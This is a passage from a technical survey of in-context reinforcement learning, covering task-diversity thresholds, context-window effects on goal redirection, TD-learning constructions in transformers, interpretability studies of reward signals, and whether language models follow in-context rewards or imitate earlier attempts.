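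Imprecise memory of thousands of training tasks doesn't fully explain why the network does well on new ones. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the narrow reasoner a prior that also covered tasks close to each training task, and the network still did better on new tasks. They also found that the threshold rose only about fourfold when each task had 32 numbers instead of 8. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the count of numbers per task, so a network can apparently learn to handle the whole space after training on a very small sample of it.

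Image classification shows a similar change. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made each task by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels of handwritten digits in a different way. With few tasks, their network memorized them and gained nothing from examples in the context. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which training task it had been given. With at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks, a large enough network learned new tasks from the examples. After training on digits and seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it classified the next one correctly 62% of the time. On small colour photographs its accuracy was only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

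If ICRL agents go through the same stages, the number of training tasks partly determines whether a changed reward has no effect, switches the agent to a familiar goal or leads it to a new one. The earlier results from the room with a key and a door seem to fit this pattern.

The variety of training tasks must matter as well as their number, because even a thousand goals can all be similar. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training set contained only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. They varied this angle. When it was below about 120°, the network did well only on directions inside the training region. Above 120°, it did about equally well on all directions, including nearly opposite ones. With noisy data, the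 change came at about 135°. An ideal Bayesian with the training prior could not generalize this way, since its best guess must stay inside the training region. Goddard and colleagues point out that the network generalizes because it does not match this ideal.

The result is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because the network had trained on nearly the whole space. In ten dimensions, a region that reaches out to 120° contains about 94% of all directions, although the directions the network had missed were the ones least like the centre of its training. But a region of 45° contains less than 1% of all directions, and networks trained on that region already did somewhat better outside it than the ideal Bayesian.

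A narrow prior also speeds up learning on familiar tasks. With only a few examples in context, the networks that Goddard and colleagues trained on narrow regions made better predictions on these tasks than ordinary least squares, a general method with no prior. Designers who want an agent to adapt after two or three rewards therefore have a reason to keep its training narrow, but that would also restrict the goals it could adapt to.

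Uneven training can have a similar effect, even if every task is present. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which concerns the training of language-model agents, analyses a toy problem with two contexts and two actions. The policy is

P(action 1) = σ(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂),

where z₁ and z₂ encode the context and σ turns log-odds into a probability. The terms with w change with the context, and the terms with b favour one action in every context. If one action is best too often in training, the policy can raise its average reward by increasing the bias towards it. The paper proves that a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, reaches a policy that depends on the context if the tasks are balanced enough, and that imbalance builds in a preference that generalizes poorly.

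The formula has the same form as the calculation with two goals, where the log odds for A after n zeros are log 9 − n log 4, a fixed bias plus evidence from the context. However, the toy policy is given its context directly, while an ICRL agent must find rewards before it can work out its task from them.

### New goals in reinforcement learning

Because of that extra difficulty, the thresholds for prediction may not apply to action. An agent in a large room may never find the reward that would redirect it, whereas a network that predicts numbers receives useful examples whatever it does.

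Rentschler and Roberts (2025) ran into this problem in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid with hidden holes and gets a reward of 1 at the goal. The model could follow a reward to a new goal, and on maps it had not trained on, its score rose by about 900% as its record grew. But it needed help finding the reward. It performed poorly when it chose all its own moves from the start, so in the tests a program made random moves at first and gradually handed over control during the first 20 episodes.

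The results for Vintix II depend on whether the whole task is new or only the position of the goal. On familiar robot-arm tasks with a new goal position, the network reached 85% of the expert's score starting with an empty context. On the 46 tasks outside its training, starting with an empty context worked about as well as starting with demonstrations in eight of ten domains. It worked less well than demonstrations on new tasks for robot arms and for pairs of robot hands. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at exploiting what they have found but still limited at exploring.

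Vintix II also cannot transfer to an entirely new domain, whatever rewards it receives. It uses separate input and output layers for each group of tasks that share the same format of observations and actions. If a new task has a different format, the network has no layers for reading the observations or producing the actions.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret success on unfamiliar tasks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats improvement on bandits with reversed best arms as a sign that the network runs a reinforcement learning process in its forward pass, though a broad enough prior could also explain the improvement. Leaving whole kinds of task out of training would be more informative. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) does this by training on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack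 and testing on others such as Mastermind and a maze. The games' rules and best strategies differ so much that a strategy copied from one would be of little use in another.

### How long a redirection lasts

Because a redirection exists only in the context, clearing the context ends it. In the example with two goals, the agent returns to odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A and goes to A again, however long it had been going to B. Two more rewards of zero would send it back to B. Two copies of the agent with the same weights can pursue different goals at the same time if their records differ.

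Many agents use a sliding window instead. When the context of Vintix II is full, the program removes the oldest step to make room for the newest. Suppose the agent with two goals has a window of 20 visits and has switched to B. As long as B keeps giving rewards, new evidence replaces the old and the agent keeps choosing B. If the program stopped recording visits but kept removing old ones, it would eventually remove the last evidence for B, and the agent would go back to A.

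A very short window can prevent redirection. If the window held a single visit, the odds for A could never fall below 2.25, and the agent would always stay at A. With prior odds of 99 to 1, the window would have to hold at least four visits for redirection to be possible.

A long record creates the opposite problem when the goal moves. Suppose the agent visits A 100 times while the goal is there and receives about 80 rewards and 20 zeros, which multiply the odds for A by 4⁶⁰. Then the goal moves to B. The next 100 visits to A bring about 20 rewards and 80 zeros, which cancel the earlier evidence and return the odds to 9 to 1. The agent needs a few more visits before it favours B. An agent that assumes the goal is fixed therefore needs about as many visits to give it up as it made while confirming it.

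If the same agent remembered only its last 20 visits, it would typically switch about 12 visits after the goal moved, whether the goal had been at A for 20 visits or 20,000. Forgetting older visits helps the agent correct an outdated goal sooner, but it also makes the agent quicker to abandon a good one after a run of misleading zero rewards.

An agent that has learned that goals move can also reverse quickly without forgetting. Suppose an ideal reasoner assumes a 5% chance that the goal switches places before each visit. It can never be more than 95% sure that the goal is at A when it arrives there. Two zeros in a row are enough to make B more likely, however many rewards came before.

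Training can teach something like this. Rentschler and Roberts used sequences in which the map changed every 20 to 40 episodes. They report that the trained model gave priority to recent interactions over outdated ones and kept performing well when its environment changed. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds theoretical support. It considers arms whose rewards drift or jump, and measures how much reward an agent loses compared with making the best choice at each moment. It proves that a transformer designed for this setting can keep the total loss over T choices to the best achievable rate, which is T^(2/3) when the total amount of change is bounded. In that case, the average loss per choice falls towards zero. With LinUCB, a standard algorithm that assumes fixed rewards, the total loss can grow in proportion to T, so the average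 may not fall.

An agent can't learn to favour recent rewards from shuffled records, which Polubarov and colleagues used to train Vintix II. If column 2 gave rewards for a while and column 8 gives them now, an agent trained this way won't have learned to give the later rewards more weight. The earlier rewards keep influencing its choices until they drop out of the context window.

Stored memories can make a redirection last much longer than any context window. Run and Ding describe agents whose context includes summaries and records that a separate program retrieves from storage. They point out that old evidence can help while it matches the current task, hurt after the task changes, and help again if the old task returns. Clearing such an agent's context would not necessarily end a redirection, because the program might later put the same rewards back.

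How the program selects memories also affects the goal. Run and Ding object to judging stored evidence only by whether it resembles the present situation or came with a high return, since neither shows that it is still valid. If a program retrieved only rewarded visits, the agent with two goals would keep seeing its old rewards from A but never the zeros that followed. The odds for A would stay high long after the goal had moved. They recommend testing how quickly an agent recovers after a change and how much outdated records affect it. The test should cover the memory system together with the network.

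## What happens inside the network when a reward arrives

The Bayesian account predicts when an agent will change its goal, but different computations inside a network could produce the same change. Most research on which computation networks use has looked for temporal difference (TD) learning, a standard reinforcement learning method for learning from each reward as it arrives.

TD learning keeps an estimate V(s) of the *value* of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there under its current policy. After each step, it calculates a prediction error:

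δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here s is the state the agent left, s′ is the state it reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The program then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

Suppose the goal is in column 8 of a grid, the episode ends there, γ is 0.9 and the fraction is 0.5. All values start at 0. When the agent steps onto the goal from column 7, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of column 7 rises to 0.5. The next time the agent moves from column 6 to column 7, it receives no reward, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of column 6 rises to 0.225. If the goal then disappears, the next step from column 7 to column 8 gives δ = 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the value of column 7 falls to 0.25.

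An ordinary program stores these values in a table or in a network's weights, but an agent with frozen weights would have to work them out from the rewards in its context.

### TD updates in the forward pass

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a transformer can do this. Their transformer uses *linear attention*, a simplified form of the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. Each column of the input describes one step and contains a list of numbers φ that encodes the state, the next state's list multiplied by γ, and the reward. A last column holds the state whose value the network should estimate.

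For one particular choice of weights, the network's estimate after layer l is exactly wₗ · φ(s), where w₀ = 0 and

wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + (α/n) Σⱼ δⱼφⱼ.

Here n is the number of steps in the context, α sets the size of the update, and δⱼ is the prediction error for step j, calculated with the current wₗ. Each layer therefore performs one round of TD learning on the whole record. If the record contains only the moves from column 6 to column 7 and from column 7 to the goal, and α/n is 0.5, the estimates develop like this:

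| After layer | Value of column 7 | Value of column 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |

The correct values are 1 and 0.9. If each cell has a separate code, each layer extends the reward's effect one step further back, so after three layers a cell four steps from the goal would still have a value of 0.

The weights in this construction are the same for every task. Apart from the update size, they are all 1, -1 or 0, and none of them refers to a particular cell. The estimates come entirely from the rewards in the record. If every reward is 0, every prediction error is 0 and the estimates stay at 0. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every estimate.

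This proof shows only that such weights exist, and training might never find them. But Wang and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated tasks, only to estimate values well, and its weights closely matched the construction. This did not happen when the state codes or the transition probabilities were the same in every task, which fits the earlier evidence that varied training tasks matter. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* later proved that the TD weights are among those that minimize a training loss. That proof assumes the network is given the average next state for every state, which an agent would normally have to estimate from experience. It also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum.

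Ordinary transformers use softmax attention rather than linear attention. Softmax turns similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with softmax attention can also perform a version of TD learning, in which a prediction error counts for more if it comes from a state similar to the one being evaluated. The transformer's error is guaranteed to shrink with more layers and a longer record, but only if attention is very concentrated. With γ at 0.9, each state would have to give more than 95% of its attention to records of that same state. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), a transformer with linear attention performs the updates by generating text. Each token it writes carries out one update, so it can make more updates than it has layers.

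These networks estimate values but don't choose actions. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) extended the proofs to two algorithms that improve a policy: SARSA, which applies TD learning to the values of actions, and actor-critic, which adjusts a policy alongside a value estimate. They showed that a single layer of linear attention can perform either update. A separate program uses the network's output to choose the next 20 actions, then puts the results and the latest output into the input, so the learned values are in the context and anyone can read them.

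Liang and Lai trained the network to copy the updates of the ordinary algorithms, so it is less surprising that it learned them. On 100 new tasks, the frozen network's returns closely followed those of the algorithms it had copied. Liang and Lai's proof that training converges applies only when the weights start close to a solution. A version of the network with a single softmax attention head did not match the ordinary algorithm.

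The proofs and the small trained networks show that frozen weights can contain a complete procedure for using rewards. The weights in these constructions contain no goal and no value for any particular state. But the results don't show that a large network trained for something else uses the same procedure.

### Prediction errors in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for TD learning in the language model Llama 3 70B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

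In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again to receive points. It played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each game. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best pair of choices, while the smaller 8B model performed roughly at chance. Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action under the best policy, predicted Llama's choices better than a model that considered only the immediate reward, and much better than one that repeated common past actions.

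Demircan and colleagues then compared the features inside Llama with the prediction errors of the Q-learning model. One feature, about two fifths of the way through the network, had a correlation of 0.58 with these errors, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. The feature's activation jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected fruit.

Before each of Llama's choices, the researchers also replaced the activations at that point with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with the feature set to 0. Llama then scored significantly worse, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. Doing the same to the feature least related to prediction errors did not worsen the fit. Multiplying the original feature by −10 weakened the traces of values and prediction errors in later parts of the network.

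These interventions are good evidence that Llama uses the feature when it learns from points, but weaker evidence that the feature carries a TD error in particular, since losing any signal about surprising events might also harm learning. A more direct test would be to increase the feature's activation after one choice and check whether Llama makes that choice more often.

In the second task, Llama had to predict the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 by 5 grid. This tests whether Llama can model a reward-driven agent, not whether it pursues rewards itself. It predicted the same moves better when the record contained the real rewards than when the rewards were random. Setting four features related to prediction errors to 0 made its predictions much worse, while doing the same to unrelated features had little effect.

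Two other changes to the rewards had more limited effects. Removing the rewards reduced accuracy only after the agents' early exploration. Swapping their signs had an even smaller effect, possibly because the goal still stood out as the only cell with a different reward.

Experiments by Demircan and colleagues count against the idea that Llama simply looks up the best earlier episode and repeats its moves. In the small grid, this lookup rule made almost the same predictions as Llama, so they tried a 7 by 7 grid in which every episode began somewhere new. There the rule stayed near chance, while Llama learned to predict the moves. Other rules that generalize across starting points could also explain this result.

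The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words produced by a random walk on a hidden network of 15 linked words, and had to predict the next word. TD learning can estimate which words tend to follow, and again a feature tracked the prediction errors. Setting that feature to 0 reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible accuracy was 25%.

So Llama may have a general mechanism for learning from surprises, with rewards as one kind of surprise. The researchers trained separate autoencoders for each task, so the results don't establish whether the same feature was involved in all three. They found similar correlations in two other language models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, although neither did as well as Llama at the fruit task.

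In the two reward tasks, the researchers found signals inside Llama for values and prediction errors, computed from the current record. They did not trace the circuit that computes these signals, so how Llama does it remains unknown. They also did not find a lasting goal of getting points. The prompt for the first task told Llama to get as many points as possible, which would be enough to explain why it tried.

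A language model's attention to its earlier attempts may also depend on the rewards they received. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) examined Qwen3-32B as it wrote a series of creative texts, each given a reward of 1 or 10. Of 2,048 attention heads, the units that decide which parts of the input to draw on, 597 showed a significant correlation between their attention to a text and its reward. About 5%, or roughly 100, would do so by chance. Some heads attended more to the texts with a reward of 10, and others to those with a reward of 1. This is only a correlation, and the better texts presumably differed from the worse ones in other ways too.

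### Maps and marked routes

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a different mechanism in small transformers that had learned to navigate. They trained the networks to predict the best action, using Lee and colleagues' method. They call each entry in a network's record a memory token. Every new environment used unfamiliar codes for its states, so the network had to infer the layout as well as the location of the reward.

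In a 5 by 5 grid, the agent did almost as well as possible once its record contained a single reward. Ordinary Q-learning programs trained on the same records did much worse. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the agent took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, often through cells it had never visited. Random moves would have produced the shortest route 2% of the time.

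Fang and Rajan trained simple decoders on the network's activations and found that, by the second of its three layers, they could read the agent's position and the direction of the goal. They also blocked the network's attention to particular memories. In the second layer, blocking memories from near the agent's current position or the goal made its choices worse, but the network did not need memories from the middle of the route. They concluded that the network builds a map, calculates the angle from the agent to the goal, and moves the agent in that direction.

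Decoders also recovered apparent values from the activations, but these were probably a by-product of the map, so they are weak evidence of TD learning. The decoders recovered values based on straight-line distance more accurately than values based on the number of moves, and an agent that can't move diagonally needs the number of moves to estimate its return. This result is a good reason for caution about any study that finds values with a decoder alone.

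The second environment was a branching maze with 127 positions and a reward at the end of one branch. The best move was back towards the entrance in all but six positions, which were on the route from the entrance to the reward. Fang and Rajan propose that the network marks the memories on this route, then checks its memories of its current position and moves towards the entrance unless one of them is marked.

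The researchers could decode from a memory token whether it belonged to the route. In the last layer, the network still chose correctly when it could attend only to memories of its current position, but it did worse when these memories came only from off the route. The decoding results are correlational, but restricting attention is an intervention, and together they are fairly strong evidence that the network stores the results of its calculations in its memory tokens.

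Fang and Rajan also set every reward in the record to zero. In the grid, the network's map of the environment hardly changed. In the maze, their measure of how well the activations matched the layout changed more, but they consider that measure imperfect, and the branching pattern was still clearly visible. Without rewards, the agent in the maze mostly moved towards the entrance. It could still learn the layout from its past moves, but nothing in the record indicated which branch to take.

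Changing the input this way separates the map from the goal. The weights supplied a way to build the map, a way to use a reward, and a default move. The agent got the goal's location from the reward in the context.

These results may disagree with the TD results because the networks had to learn different things. Wang and colleagues' network had to compute values, while Fang and Rajan's had to choose the best move in environments with a single goal, where locating the goal is enough. With a map, one reward can change the agent's direction throughout the grid, including in places it has never been, whereas TD updates change the values of states along the recorded routes, a step further back with each update.

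### Why a value estimate needs a context

In all of these networks, a value estimate is the output of a calculation with two inputs, the state s and the context C:

estimated value = f_θ(s, C).

The weights θ fix the function f, but its output also depends on the state s and the context C. The same cell can therefore have a high value after a reward in column 2 and a low one after a reward in column 8. If the context is an empty record, Wang and colleagues' construction would return 0 for every state, while another network might return an average over its training tasks, reflecting the same task prior that posterior sampling starts from.

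The way the network represents a value can still be stable enough for a decoder to read. Fang and Rajan's decoders could read the goal's direction in environments they had not been trained on, although the direction was different each time.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found a similar kind of stability in language models. They identified "value neurons", fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer, that help predict, before a model starts to write, whether it will answer a question correctly. The most important ones were in much the same positions across three sets of questions. Setting 1% of the neurons in a single early layer to 0 cut one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while removing random neurons hardly changed it. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons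 they chose may simply have unusually large activations.

The "value" these neurons represent is the model's chance of success, and the prompts contain no record of past rewards, so the neurons are not evidence of ICRL. This value still depends on the input, because the neurons cannot indicate a chance of success until the model has read a question. An auditor could use sample contexts to find where a network represents values, but would need the agent's actual record to read the values that guide it after deployment.

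## Whether language models follow rewards placed in their context

Most of the agents described so far learned to use rewards because their training tasks required it. But developers trained general language models to predict text and follow instructions, not to improve from scored attempts. These models still often do better on a task when their context includes earlier attempts and scores, and researchers disagree about why. *Reward Is Enough* treats the improvement as reinforcement learning in the forward pass. Kwon and colleagues attribute most of it to imitation of the attempts and only a small part to the scores.

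The dispute began with bandit problems, when Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) asked *Can large language models explore in-context?* *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites that study for the finding that language-model agents do not explore robustly without substantial interventions. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) reported a more positive result. Its models chose a label for each input and received a reward for the choice, but never saw the correct label. Models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters learned this way, although the process was unstable and the researchers had to correct for that. The rewards themselves may not have caused the learning, because a guess that earned a reward is also a correct example, and language models can learn from correct examples without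 rewards.

### A loop of attempts and scores

The method in *Reward Is Enough* is a simple loop:

1. The model receives a task and writes an answer.
2. A program or a language model gives the answer a numerical score.
3. The answer and its score, marked "Reward", go into the context.
4. The model tries the task again with its earlier attempts and scores in view.

The model gets instructions, but its only feedback is the numbers. In one version, two instructions alternate: to give an answer completely different from all earlier ones, and to give an answer that will earn a higher reward. In another, the model chooses between the two.

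The best-known result comes from GPT-4.1 on 100 problems from the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each step of an attempt: 3 if 24 was surely still reachable, 1 if it was likely reachable, and 0 if it was impossible to reach. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model calculated 9 + 10 = 19 and then 19 − 13 = 6, which left 4 and 6. Both steps scored 3. The model then added 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them, and that step scored 0. A model that uses such scores can keep the first two steps and change only the last.

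These scores are the observed reward. A mathematics program measured success separately by checking whether the expression equalled 24, and GPT-4.1 never received the result. After 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the problems with alternating instructions and 84% when it chose for itself. Best-of-N, which draws many independent answers and keeps the best, solved 49%. Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model writes comments on its own attempts, solved 47% and 44%.

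The 90% counts every problem that the model solved at least once, so it is not the chance that its latest answer was right. Success on individual attempts rose and fell as the instructions alternated. Best-of-N had the same advantage, because the researchers used the true check to pick its best answer. But varied answers do better on a measure that counts any success, and half of the alternating instructions were to be different. To test whether variety alone explained the result, the researchers ran the loop with only that instruction and no rewards, and it did significantly worse. Performance also dropped when they set every reward to 0, though the paper plots this drop without giving its size.

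Since GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself, they gave it no outside information. They may have helped by making it check its arithmetic at each step. A second experiment is better evidence that a model can learn something new from a numerical reward. GPT-4.1 mini had to write abstracts from the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that its version recovered. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44 and Reflexion reached 0.46, but the loop with rewards kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

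A longer abstract can contain more of the original's words, so the model may partly have learned to write longer abstracts. That would still be a response to the reward, unless the abstracts grew only because the model was building on its earlier ones. A run with scrambled scores could distinguish these explanations.

### Changing only the rewards

Kwon and colleagues made this kind of change on other tasks. They began with a similar loop in which Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, worked on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Two of these, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are programming tests in which the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text game about school science experiments. In separate runs, they recorded the true rewards, flipped them so that the best attempts had the lowest scores, replaced them with random values,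 or left them out.

The model did much better with a memory containing true rewards than with no memory. It did nearly as well when the rewards were flipped, and making them random or removing them also made little difference. However, these comparisons could have missed a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of true rewards compared with no rewards ran from a loss of 6 percentage points in tests passed to a gain of 13.

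In a growing memory, different rewards can lead to different attempts, which then affect later ones. So the researchers also ran a test with a fixed memory, in which a model saw the same five attempts whatever the rewards. They tried six models on 30 tasks from each programming benchmark, giving 360 model-task pairs. They called a pair reward-sensitive if the model did better with true rewards than in each of three other conditions: no memory, flipped rewards and random rewards. Only 14 pairs qualified. In another 133, the model beat its no-memory score, but true rewards did not beat both flipped and random rewards. In the remaining 213, the model did not beat its no-memory score.

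The figure of 14 in 360 overstates the case because it includes pairs without improvement, which cannot be used to determine what causes improvement. Excluding them leaves 14 out of 147. If rewards had no effect and ties were rare, true rewards would still beat both alternatives in at least a third of those 147 pairs by chance. The actual share was about a tenth, so ties were probably common. The study counts ties as insensitive to reward, including those on tasks where the model passes every test regardless of the rewards. With a growing memory, half of the improvement on MBPP+ was reward-sensitive, slightly more than expected by chance.

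The most informative experiment measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated its earlier programs. For each task, the researchers put ten attempts in the context and followed the one with the lowest reward and the one with the highest. They calculated how much the presence of an attempt raised the model's probability of writing it again:

gain = log P(attempt | all ten attempts) − log P(attempt | the other nine),

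averaged over the tokens of the attempt. They also generated 500 programs under each condition and counted those with the same structure as the original.

| What the context contained | Worst attempt: gain | Worst attempt: repeated | Best attempt: gain | Best attempt: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts | – | 0.7% | – | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 3.1% | 0.162 | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 2.5% | 0.173 | 3.0% |
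| Same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 0.474 | 3.0% | 0.145 | 1.6% |

Showing the worst attempt without a reward raised the log-probability of its tokens by 0.416 on average, making each about 52% more likely. Adding rewards changed that gain by at most 0.058, or 14%. As reinforcement learning predicts, a low reward always made the model less likely to repeat an attempt, a high one made it more likely, and flipping the reward reversed the effect. But even when the worst attempt was shown with its true low reward, the model produced it more than three times as often as it did with no attempts in the context.

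The reward matters more in other comparisons from the same data. Replacing a true low reward with a false high one changes the gain for the worst attempt by 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing that attempt. Showing the best attempt without a reward raised the repeat rate by 0.7 percentage points, and adding the true reward raised it by another 1.2. These rates are small, and the paper's appendix gives somewhat different ones for flipped rewards, so they are weak evidence on the size of the effect. They suggest that a reward may do more to make this model repeat a success than avoid a failure.

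### The imitation explanation

Kwon and colleagues argue that a language model improves mainly because it has relevant attempts to imitate. Whether the model repeated an attempt depended more on the attempt's position in the context than on its score. Moving the best attempt to the end of the context raised its repeat rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. Setting every reward to 0 only lowered the share of programs that matched any attempt in the context from 30.5% to about 27%, compared with 16.3% when the context held no attempts. Telling the model to try something meaningfully different had even less effect.

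The attempts didn't have to be correct either. On MBPP+, the average score was 0.245 with intact attempts in the context, 0.243 with their lines shuffled and 0.242 with a random token inserted to break the syntax. With attempts at a different task, it fell to 0.122. The researchers compare this to earlier work where language models still learned from examples with random labels, apparently because the examples showed what kind of input and answer to expect. The test didn't include a run without memory, so it shows that damaged attempts were about as useful as intact ones, but not that either kind helped.

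The model must also have picked up something more general than the exact text of the attempts, such as the approach or the names of useful functions, because a copied program with broken syntax would fail every test. This kind of imitation would raise scores even if the model had no tendency to seek reward. It would also make the model hard to redirect towards behaviour that none of its attempts contained.

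### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study suggests that language models fail to detect the scores. *Reward Is Enough* identified 597 attention heads in Qwen3-32B that responded to labels of 1 or 10. The researchers had assigned these labels at random, so better writing in the texts labelled 10 can't explain the correlation. The dispute is about how much the scores change what a model writes.

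Part of the answer may lie in the tasks. In the Game of 24, the model got a score for each step, which showed where an attempt had gone wrong. A program that passes 60% of its tests has a mistake somewhere, but the score doesn't indicate the line. Given only that number, a model can do little more than decide which attempts to build on. (Because the models saw only pass rates, these experiments also reveal little about what happens when coding models get detailed but wrong test results.)

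Both studies used ScienceWorld, so the tasks cannot fully explain their different results, but the models differed greatly in their ability on it. The best attempts by GPT-4.1 mini in the reward loop averaged 88 points out of 100. In the fixed-memory tests, Qwen-3.5-9B's mean score was below zero, which is possible because a disastrous action can bring a penalty of 100. Best scores are naturally higher than means, but the gap is so wide that the smaller model probably had few good attempts to prefer. ScienceWorld also describes the result of every action in words, so the agent can learn that a command failed even if the reward is deleted.

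The instructions also differed. *Reward Is Enough* told models to aim for higher rewards, whereas Kwon and colleagues' standard programming prompt listed the earlier attempts with their success rates and just asked for code. Their ScienceWorld prompt told the model to imitate high-scoring behaviour but required a single action with no explanation. They report that instructions to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards did not change their overall finding.

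One result in their appendix points the other way. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought about the earlier attempts before answering, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of its programs and the worst in 1.3%. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0% and 2.5%. So reasoning may help a model act on rewards, although GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering and were no more sensitive to rewards than the other models in the fixed-memory test. The form of the reward matters too. On ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards did hurt performance when the researchers replaced the numbers with words ranging from "failure" to "success".

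The two ways of altering rewards test different things. Setting them all to 0 removes the differences between attempts but also labels every attempt a failure. In the Game of 24, a 0 after a good first step means that 24 is out of reach, so a model that followed that score would abandon a promising start. The drop in performance is therefore evidence that GPT-4.1 uses the rewards, but it may not use them to find better answers. Flipping the rewards keeps the differences but reverses their meaning. A model that strongly follows rewards should then do worse than it would with no rewards, and Qwen-3.5-9B did not. Flipping GPT-4.1's scores in the Game of 24 would test the claim in *Reward Is Enough* more directly.

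Kwon and colleagues also acknowledged limits to their conclusion. Their open models had 4 to 9 billion parameters, their proprietary ones were mid-range, and they tested none with more than 100 billion. They left out models trained specifically for ICRL, such as agents trained on learning histories, and methods that turn past attempts into written lessons. Larger models may well depend more on rewards. In Demircan and colleagues' fruit game, for example, the 70B version of Llama 3 did well and the 8B version did not. The 70B model could not have done well just by copying the early random choices, because only the points showed which pair of choices was best.

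Editing the reward numbers in the context is therefore probably a weak way to redirect small general models. Experiments on stronger models suggest that they follow rewards more, but those experiments separated the effect of the rewards from the effect of the attempts less carefully.

### Training language models to adapt

Training can make even a small language model depend on rewards. In the fixed-memory test of six models, Llama 3.1 8B had just one reward-sensitive task out of 30 on each benchmark. After Rentschler and Roberts trained it on Frozen Lake, it reached the goal on new maps in 10% of early episodes and 90% of later ones. Some of that rise came from the gradual removal of the random moves at the start. But the model could not see the map, and an episode ended whether the player reached the goal or fell into a hole, so the reward was what distinguished the two outcomes.

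The researchers had shuffled the training episodes for each map, so the model could not have learned that later attempts tend to be better. It also combined pieces of different attempts. On each of ten maps, the context contained two crossing paths, only one of which led to the goal, and the model had to start on one and switch to the other. It succeeded on all ten, so it was doing more than repeating a rewarded episode.

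Two more recent projects train language models over several attempts at the same task, as RL² did with small recurrent networks. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task. Leaving aside discounting within an attempt, they credited an action with

rewards in the rest of this attempt + γ × (return of the next attempt) + γ² × (return of the one after that),

where γ was usually 0.6. Suppose success is worth 1. If the first attempt fails but the second succeeds, the actions in the first still earn a credit of 0.6, whereas ordinary training on single attempts would give them nothing.

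On Minesweeper, the resulting model solved 44% of the games on the first attempt and 74% within three. The best model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 52% on the first attempt but only 55% within three. Training across attempts seems to have taught the model to give up some immediate success to learn about the board.

In this set-up, the model stops as soon as it succeeds, so every earlier attempt in its context is a failure. Training therefore gives it practice at trying something else after a failure, but much less practice at comparing a high-scoring attempt with a low-scoring one. A model trained this way might be easy to move off an answer by marking it as failed, but harder to move towards a particular alternative by giving that alternative a high score. Qwen-3.5-9B had no such training, and in the replay experiment, marking all the earlier attempts as failures only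 slightly reduced how often it repeated them.

After each failure, the model also wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that keeping only these reflections worked better than keeping only the raw attempts. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model succeeded within three attempts 56.4% of the time with reflections and 34.8% with raw attempts. This fits with the replay results. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the attempts with written notes, the share of programs that matched an earlier attempt fell to about 12%, below the rate with no memory. The model can copy a raw failure as if it were an example, whereas it can use a note about the failure to work out what to change.

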